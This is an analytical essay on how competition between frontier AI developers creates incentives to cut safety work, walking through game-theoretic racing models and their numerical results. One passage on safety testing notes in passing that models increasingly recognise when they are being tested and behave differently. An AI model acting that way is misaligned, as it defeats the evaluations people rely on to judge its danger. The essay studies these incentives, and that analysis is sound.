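# Racing Incentives and Safety Shortcuts in AI Development

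## Prizes, penalties and the decision to cut a corner

A company competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) can cut a corner, or take a shortcut, by leaving out or weakening safety work to gain speed or performance, whether or not a rule forbids it. The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest level of capability. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can push each company to invest less in safety than it would without rivals, even if most of them would prefer a safer outcome for everyone.

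In economics, a tournament is a contest in which rewards depend on rank rather than absolute performance. The race between AI developers is at least partly a tournament. In a tournament, whether a shortcut is worth taking depends on how much it improves the chance of winning, how much winning is worth, what happens if someone finds out, and who bears the harm if the product turns out to be dangerous.

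### What safety work consists of

Testing is a large part of safety work. Evaluators check whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One uses standard sets of questions or simulated tasks. The other is red-teaming, in which a group plays the adversary and looks for inputs that get round the model's restrictions, adapting its attacks to that model.

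Companies use the testers' findings to develop safeguards, including content filters, monitoring of the system in use, checks on users' identities, and staged releases that let the company step in when something goes wrong. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Security work overlaps with these safeguards because it protects the model and its data against break-ins, tampering and misuse.

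Researchers work on alignment to make a model behave as its developers intend. This work is needed because the mathematical objective used in training captures only part of what developers want. Learning to predict the next word in a text does not by itself make a model accurate or helpful, and corrections made after the initial training do not always carry over to new situations. Bengio and colleagues mention safeguards that fail when a user writes in a language uncommon in the training data.

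Safety testing has no natural stopping point. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but nobody can yet give that kind of assurance for an AI model. A developer can therefore stop testing early without breaking a clear standard, which makes this shortcut easy to take and hard for outsiders to recognise.

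Safety work takes time, staff and computing power. Askell and colleagues list spending on data, testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical research to make a system reliable. Delay may matter more than the spending. A company that holds back a model for another month of tests can lose customers to a less cautious rival, and some developers have reportedly shortened their tests. While researchers and processors are being used to study how a model might fail, they are unavailable for building its successor. Some safety measures also weaken the product, such as a speed limit on a self-driving car (Askell and colleagues' example), and some lead a company to drop a profitable product.

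It is difficult to tell from outside how much safety work slows developers or weakens their products overall, because developers keep much of the relevant information private. This safety-speed trade-off probably varies a good deal between kinds of work. Some safety work doesn't slow a company down, and work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

### Risk-taking and rule-breaking

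Cutting corners can mean taking risks or breaking rules. Risk-taking means choosing a wider spread of outcomes without breaking any rule. For example, an ice hockey coach whose team is a goal down in the last minutes may replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes the team more likely to score but also more likely to concede. Rule-breakers gain an advantage by violating a rule or a promise, and they face a penalty if they are caught. The sprinter Ben Johnson won the 100 metres at the 1988 Olympics with the help of a banned steroid, and officials took away his gold medal three days later.

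The chance of being caught matters only in Johnson's case, because a drug test could expose him. Everyone in the arena can already see the coach's empty net, and he isn't penalized for being seen, so more surveillance wouldn't change his decision. He may still lose heavily if the gamble fails.

The same conduct by an AI developer can be either a risk or a breach. Suppose a developer tests a model for two weeks when six would have been prudent. If no law or promise sets a minimum, it has taken a risk. If it had publicly committed to six weeks, it has broken a promise and may face consequences if this is discovered. Conduct that was once only risky can now be a breach. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out what they plan to do as their models grow more capable, and Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices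 into legal requirements.

### When a shortcut pays

The decision rule is short. A shortcut pays when the added chance of winning, multiplied by the prize gap, exceeds the expected penalty plus the racer's own share of the added harm. The prize gap is the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. In symbols:

(p₁ − p₀) × G > E + h

Here p₀ is the chance of winning with all the safety work done, p₁ is the chance with the shortcut, G is the prize gap, E is the expected penalty, and h is the part of the expected added harm that falls on the racer. For pure risk-taking, E is zero.

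Take a prize of 100, with nothing for the loser. A racer that does its safety work wins half the time, so racing clean is worth 50 on average. With the shortcut it wins six times in ten. If an inspector catches it, however, it loses any prize and pays a fine of 20. Leave harm aside for the moment and write q for the chance of being caught. The shortcut is then worth

(1 − q) × 60 − q × 20 = 60 − 80q

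and this is more than 50 as long as q is below 10/80, or 0.125. A racer that expects an inspector to catch it less than one time in eight does better by cheating. The expected penalty here is 80q, and three quarters of it comes from the forfeited winnings, with only a quarter from the fine.

The same steps with other numbers give a general threshold for this kind of penalty, where F is the fine:

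q* = ((p₁ − p₀) × G − h) / (p₁ × G + F)

The table keeps the chances of winning at 0.5 and 0.6, sets h at zero and varies the prize and the fine.

| Prize | Fine | Shortcut pays while the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.038 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.161 |

A larger fine lowers the threshold, so even a weak inspector deters corner-cutting. A larger prize raises it, but never above one in six, because a disqualified racer loses the larger prize too. The fine and the prize affect the threshold only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it at 0.125.

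That ceiling disappears if the inspector can impose the fine of 20 but cannot take away the prize. The shortcut is then worth taking up to a 0.5 chance of being caught, and with any prize above 200 it is worth taking even when the racer is certain to be caught. A fine of any size on an AI company is closer to this second case unless the regulator also takes the product off the market or the scandal drives customers away.

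The threshold falls once the harm is included. If the shortcut adds an expected harm of 40 and the racer bears a tenth of it, the racer's share is 4 and the threshold drops from 0.125 to 0.075. The other 36 falls on people who have no say in the decision. This is the hazard externality, the part of the danger a developer creates that falls on others and that it therefore ignores. If the racer had to bear a quarter of the harm, it would gain nothing from the shortcut even with no inspector. Askell and colleagues illustrate the point with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. For AI, Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown, where the victim suffers harm that the developer doesn't bear.

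The rule simplifies by assuming that the racer knows the probabilities, which no AI developer knows precisely, and by counting only the racer's own gains and losses. Askell and colleagues make an assumption similar to the second but say they do not believe it, because the people who run and staff AI companies care about what their products do, and this mostly pushes towards caution. They treat the pure profit-seeker as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them behave that way.

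More importantly, the rule holds the rival's conduct fixed. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) drops that restriction in a model of two competing teams. A contestant wants her team to cheat only if she thinks the other team's probability of cheating is below some cut-off, and a higher expected fine lowers the cut-off. If the cut-off is above one, she wants her team to cheat whatever the other team does. In this model, a rival's cheating makes one's own less attractive. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, where each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or may. The direction of the effect in practice depends on how the contest works and cannot be determined from the one-player rule.

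### The race in late 2026

Applying the rule to AI requires a rough estimate of the prize gap, and it isn't obvious that being first is worth much. Askell and colleagues note that an early leader can keep its methods secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that they often do better than the first company. The race may also have no fixed end. In that case companies compete to stay in front rather than to reach a particular goal, and the temptation to trade safety for speed is strongest when the gap between them is small, since a company far ahead can take more care and still keep its lead.

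Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google are currently in front, with small gaps between them, and their order changes within weeks. On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's best model and eight ahead of Google's. A day later Google led with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November it was third again, despite having released four models in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on 3 December and the best model with freely downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. On another index, from the research group Epoch AI, the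 best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, so Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees a race between those two. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks the contest is between Anthropic and Google, because OpenAI's heavy losses make it harder to raise money, and money buys better models. Anthropic raised $107 billion when it went public in November, including a private placement. The sums at stake for the whole industry are larger. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which the leading companies will have to earn back by outpacing competitors. Governments see a prize too. President Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

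People who look at these incentives disagree about what most affects a developer's decision to cut a corner, and they hold four different views. Some think racing lowers safety because, with rivals so close and the prize so large, each developer trims its safety work when the others do or may. Others think shared danger gives rivals reason to hold back, since a bad enough accident would hurt the winner along with everyone else. A third view is that customers, staff and courts reward safety. A careless developer loses sales and good researchers and is defeated in lawsuits, so a shortcut may reduce its chance of winning. The fourth view is that the main factor is the chance of being caught, and that developers will keep to their safety rules where a breach is likely to be discovered and penalized.

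## The view that racing lowers safety

The decision rule for a single racer takes its rivals' conduct as given. People who think racing lowers safety look at how the rivals respond. They argue that when one developer takes a shortcut, caution becomes a greater disadvantage for the others, so they take shortcuts too. This can happen even if no one is greedy or reckless. In the models behind the argument, every competitor wants to avoid a catastrophe, and some would lose far more in one than they could gain by winning, but they still take risks that a developer without rivals would refuse.

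### A race between two teams

Later work often starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team raises its score as much by lowering s by 0.1 as by raising c by 0.1.

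The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, s, because the other teams never finish. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster that ruins everyone with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

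Enmity can come from good intentions as well as malice. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, describes the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as a clash of sincere beliefs, in which each distrusts the others with extremely powerful AI and thinks the world would do best if his own company won. Someone with those beliefs has a high level of enmity (e) toward his rivals.

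Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader has chosen safety level s. If the follower accepts second place, it gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to give up enough safety to close the gap, so its own safety level must fall just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

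The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Safety above Δ/e would give the follower a reason to overtake, and safety below it would add danger without benefit, since the leader would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams getting there in small steps, each reducing its safety a little because the other has, until the next cut no longer helps.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by accepting second place and would get slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking, so it doesn't try to overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower now gets nothing from the leader's success, but it would also get nothing by overtaking, because it would have to abandon safety altogether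 to win. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could be completely safe.

Both figures follow the paper's formula. When the two capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead averages a third, so at an enmity of 1 the average safety level should also be a third. This agrees with the paper's general expression for the average risk with n teams, which in this case reduces to 1 − 1/(n + 1), or two thirds for two teams.

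If the leader is tied with a rival, its safety falls to zero at any level of enmity above zero. People who hold this view therefore worry about close races, and the gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are currently small. Cowen hopes the leading companies, including Google and Meta, will roughly tie for first place in a market that stays highly competitive, but a tie for first is the worst outcome in this model.

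### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The second case is plausible because a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. The table uses their formulas to give the average chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that the full range of capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

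| Whose capability the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Against a single rival, such a team has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety barely improves that chance, and it makes the team's own victory more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, a strong leader also cuts safety if its rival is close behind. Testing firms now publish rankings of new models, so today's developers are closer to the bottom row, where capabilities are public, than to the top row, where they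 are unknown, although outsiders can't see what a company has yet to release.

More teams mean more danger throughout the table. A team with one chance in five of winning has less to lose from lowering its own safety than a team with one chance in two, because it probably won't finish first. More teams can be safer, though, when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams lower their safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two. Under the formulas, with an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once the range of capability passes about 3.8, by which point the chance of disaster has fallen to about 5%.

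Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Keeping capabilities secret would also help in some versions of their model, but they admit that secrecy gets in the way of trust.

### When one player is more reckless than the rest

All the teams in that model have the same enmity, but real competitors differ in how badly they want to win. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives a reason to doubt that the cautious ones would hold the average down.

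Each player in Polborn's model decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and so improve the player's chance of winning, but they also bring it closer to a threshold whose location nobody knows. If any player crosses the threshold, a catastrophe destroys everyone. A player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it survives but loses the contest, and π if it wins, where π can differ between players. Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who had to consider whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Compton's first reaction was that losing to the Nazis would be better than taking any such chance, which implies a π of zero. He later accepted odds of just under three in a million.

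The player with the loosest restrictions sets the level of danger. A player with tighter restrictions can therefore loosen them to match without adding risk, and doing so improves its odds of winning. It will do this if it cares about the prize at all, so all the players end up with the same restrictions. The player that values winning most alone determines how strict these can be, because it is the first to gain from loosening them further. An outcome in which every player is as reckless as possible is also always stable, since no player can reduce the danger by being careful alone. Polborn focuses on the safest stable outcome.

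He works an example in which danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. Provided that competition hasn't already pushed everyone to the loosest setting, the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × (1 + π/N)/(απ))

where N is the number of players, π is now the value of winning to the most eager of them, and α measures how decisive a stronger technology is. Set π at 0.1, so that even the most eager player would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning. If α is 3, a player whose technology is a tenth stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe with two players is 6.7%. If α is 30, the same advantage wins 95% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 41.7%, even though both players fear the catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

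Adding players makes this race safer. With five players, the two figures fall to 4.5% and 32%, and the race is most dangerous with two players as long as π is no greater than 1. A catastrophe kills a player however many rivals it has, but with more rivals, slightly loosening the restrictions is less likely to decide whether that player wins.

### More firms in one industry

A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more rivals. They study firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more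 firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that level, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained why firms would race at a loss in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

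The same critical number determines how giving each firm more resources affects safety. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. With few competitors, they can also make it safer, because firms can do safety work alongside development, but in a crowded industry they increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with two or three developers. Dziuda suggests restricting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, the three economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, partly because it would encourage private competitors to be more careful.

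A merger that turned three developers into two would thus make AI safer in one of these models and more dangerous in the other. The economists' assumption of a fixed pool seems closer to AI in the short run, when developers compete for the same chips and researchers. It fits less well over several years, because new companies also attract new money. The number of rivals is a poor guide to danger unless one also knows whether an extra rival adds resources or only divides the existing ones.

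### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much racing speeds up AI development and which incentive is responsible. He models three companies during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

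A company that moves faster gets its payoff sooner, which Gan values at 0.25% a month, and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The prize is half of everything the companies have at stake. They share the other half equally if they survive, whoever wins. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

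Going slower lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Gan measures this benefit as the fall in the hazard, which is the total danger over the whole period. Companies may not slow down even when the benefit is large, as a single company's calculation shows.

If one company alone arrives a month later, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff from the wait and another 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay makes only its own models safer, so it removes a third of the hazard that a joint delay would. The company would therefore accept the extra month only if a joint delay cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

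A common rule delays all three companies equally, so each one's chance of arriving first stays the same while the danger from all three falls. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by 0.25%, about one thirty-third of the reduction a racing company would need to justify the same delay.

The hazard externality accounts for the factor of three. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all of them have at stake, so a company that delays protects its two rivals as much as itself. It ignores the protection it gives them when choosing its speed. The calculation also leaves out losses to everyone outside the industry, so the common rule in this model is only the speed that three profit-seeking companies would choose jointly.

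In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. Capability research then gets only 0.06% of the computing power, so it nearly halts at first, but it speeds up later as total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could extend the period by at most 12 months would make it last 30 months, with a 47% risk.

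Gan then takes away one incentive at a time.

| Incentives at work | Cut in hazard needed to accept another month | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall to the risk under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total fall. Because the two incentives multiply each other, whichever is removed first accounts for most of the fall. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%.

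The contest's share also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69% of the fall if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, for an average of 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. A government that thinks the contest matters most would try to shrink the prize, while one more concerned about the externality would try to make each developer pay for the danger it creates.

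In Gan's model, the race speeds up as more companies join. With two companies, the takeoff period lasts almost 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each extra company adds its own danger instead, each may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

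### One company's restraint, full publication and audits

If these models are right, a developer that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a rule binding every developer would. In Gan's model of three companies, one slows to the pace such a rule would require, and the other two respond as they like. Its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three. A joint promise to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

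Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to slowing down, since in their model its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that when a company slows slightly, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. With three companies, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps regardless, and speed up if it is less. In his main scenario the ratio is exactly three, so they don't react.

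A company that won't slow down alone may still want a rule that slows everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support such rules partly out of public spirit, but also because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The statement fits the racing view well but is weak evidence for it, because people who were simply frightened of the technology would have signed it too.

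In Gan's model, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every company releases its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each company's research also advances that frontier for everyone, so the danger it adds rises in step with the time it saves. A company deciding how much to contribute then weighs danger against delay as the whole industry would, and companies slow to the coordinated pace without anyone ordering them to.

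This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different information. In theirs, a company learns how far ahead its rival is but still has to catch up, while in Gan's it receives the rival's discoveries, which removes the lead. Today's public rankings show companies who is ahead without giving them those discoveries. Real publication also falls short of the sharing in Gan's model, because a delay before release preserves some of the head start and companies can keep part of their research private. Foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out, can also read what companies publish.

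Audits reduce risk less than a common rule would, because they let companies keep racing. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. To see how much such an arrangement could achieve, Gan models raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The companies respond by putting all the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the same safety effort under a common rule would cut it to 4%.

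Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up because development is safer, so the risk falls only to 66%. Larger improvements lose up to about a third of their benefit to this speedup. Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their work, so his figures don't show whether the accord's controls would catch a dangerous model.

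### A single prize, a fixed trade-off and an invented scenario

Polborn's players can be reckless over a small prize if a slight advantage decides the contest. In the Armstrong model and in Gan's, however, the danger depends heavily on how much better it is to win than to lose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing is dangerous but argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If the losers keep most of what they had, enmity is low and a leader risks less by being careful. When Gan lowers the prize from a half to a quarter of what the companies have at stake, racing companies cut their capability research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%.

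Companies could also shrink the prize by agreement. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the Armstrong model a promise by every developer to give away part of any extremely large profits. Suppose the winner must donate half, and the developers consider that donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625 of its former level. If enmity was originally 1, a developer with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues find that joining is often in the firms' own interest, and more often when the race is more dangerous. The scheme requires every competitor to sign and to trust the winner to pay when it may be powerful enough to refuse.

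The trade-off between safety and speed is less rigid than these models assume. In the Armstrong model, any gain in safety sets a developer back in the race by the same amount, but some safety work need not take anything away from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his racing paper, considers a regulator that moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. Doing this early in the takeoff period cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous scenario, without delaying any new capability. Customers get poorer service, so a company that did this alone would risk losing them to competitors.

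Gan's racing model has a related weakness as an account of shortcuts. It fixes the amount of safety effort, so no company ever skips a test. All the harm comes from companies reaching dangerous capabilities before safety researchers have learned enough. Gan points out that if the companies could choose their safety effort, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. The model is therefore better evidence about the pace of development than about whether developers cut their safety work. The Armstrong model addresses shortcuts directly, but its companies choose a safety level once and never revise it. Models in which rivals watch and respond to each other can produce different results.

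The numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals for advanced AI. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) calls its proposals tentative. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be for them to choose that amount. He attributes to the contest whatever the other incentives can't explain. He acknowledges that this choice is the main reason the contest accounts for so much of the gap between 0.25% and 8.3%.

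The choice also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes companies settle at half. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the contest isn't needed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push companies past half. The median estimate of the risk in surveys of AI researchers is between 5% and 10%. Gan replies that those surveys include futures without a fast takeoff, so the figure should be higher for a model that assumes one. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher the figure should be.

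Slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn about safety. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. If the research taught the companies nothing, a slower race would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and the companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

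## The view that shared danger gives rivals reason to hold back

AI companies are racing in the sense that they are all moving fast and saying they have to. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, argues that this doesn't make speed the best choice, even for a company that cares only about itself. The companies could all be making a mistake, like chess champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

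Grace compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. Even if a city's rivals are hauling in horses too, that alone is no reason to want the biggest one in its own square. Grace thinks it matters that people get this wrong, because they use the supposed race to justify endangering others and give up on agreements, assuming that nothing could persuade their rivals to slow down.

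The teams in the Armstrong model also risk a disaster that would ruin the winner, but they still cut safety, partly because the slightest lead wins the race and partly because each team chooses its safety level only once. Changing either assumption can make caution the better choice.

### The price of a better chance of winning

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post written partly with Nuño Sempere, drops the first assumption. Two developers divide their money between safety and capabilities, and spending more on capabilities raises a developer's chance of winning gradually. A disaster is worth nothing to either of them. The first developer values its own safe AI at a and its rival's safe AI at b, which is less than a. It wins with probability f, its AI would be safe with probability s₁, and its rival's would be safe with probability s₂. It can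 therefore expect

f × a × s₁ + (1 − f) × b × s₂

Moving a little money from safety to capabilities raises f and lowers s₁. This pays only if

(relative fall in s₁) / (relative rise in f) < 1 − (b × s₂) / (a × s₁)

The right-hand side measures how much worse the developer expects to do if its rival wins, as a share of what it expects if it wins itself.

Suppose that each developer has a 50% chance of winning, that each would build a safe AI with probability 80%, and that the first values a safe AI from its rival at 70% of a safe AI of its own. The right-hand side is then 0.3. Raising the first developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55% is a relative rise of 10%, which justifies a relative fall in safety of up to about 3%, from 80% to roughly 78%. If its own AI had only a 50% chance of being safe, the right-hand side would be negative. The developer would then do better by moving money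 into safety, even though this would lower its chance of winning, because it would prefer losing to the safer rival over winning with its own riskier AI.

A rival's recklessness affects how far a developer should cut safety less than one might expect. In the post's example, the rival spends heavily on capabilities and is likely to win, while the first developer would value a safe AI equally whoever built it. As the developer moves its spending towards the rival's, its chance of winning rises steadily to one half and its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. After a reader corrected the algebra, the answer was that the developer should cut safety only if its chance of winning starts below one in four, and should stop cutting when it reaches one in four. Starting from 10%, it would go three eighths of the way towards the rival's spending, however reckless the rival is.

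Another reader objected that developers earn money and attract staff each time they release a slightly stronger model, rather than competing for a single final prize, so the pressure to go faster returns every few months. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh build this steady pressure into two economic models, which also let rivals watch each other and respond.

### When both firms would like to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology improves at a fixed speed until they stop developing it for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each advance by the leading firm may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

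A firm compares the rate at which advancing raises its profits with the rate at which advancing risks disaster. While the gain is larger, the firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, and the two face a competition problem. Once the danger is larger, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops. The firms then face a coordination problem, because both want to stop together but each needs to know that the other will stop.

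If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go on forever. Suppose both have reached the point where the danger matches the gain from pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival. If one stops, the other finds that going further alone isn't worth the risk and stops too. Each firm can foresee this, so neither has to fear stopping first. This point is the upper limit on how far they go, and the lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

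Both limits can be a long way into the danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each step forward raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% by improving its product, and at a further 50% by winning customers from a level rival. The danger starts at a rate of 20% per step and grows by about half with each step. Their formulas give these results:

| | Steps taken before the leading firm stops | Chance of disaster by then |
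|---|---|---|
| No competition for customers | 1.0 | 22% |
| Competition, lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Competition, upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

Shared danger does stop these firms, but only after competition has at least doubled the chance of disaster. The example therefore supports part of the racing view, even though the firms are rational, have full information and would all be ruined by a disaster.

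### Slow news and rivals who may never stop

When firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, keeps advancing and the danger remains. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, even though each would have stopped if it could have shown the other that it had.

Endless racing may require a very long delay before firms notice that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the danger already exceeds the gain from advancing, so both firms would stop at once if each could be sure the other would too. If their unit of time is a year, racing brings disaster after one year on average, and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Endless racing is then possible only if the delay averages more than 15 years. Safe profits are worth over eight times what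 a firm expects from racing, so even a distant prospect of them makes stopping worthwhile. Each firm would still rather stop second, to earn a little more in the meantime, but when firms notice a stop sooner, this advantage is smaller and they spend less time waiting for each other to stop.

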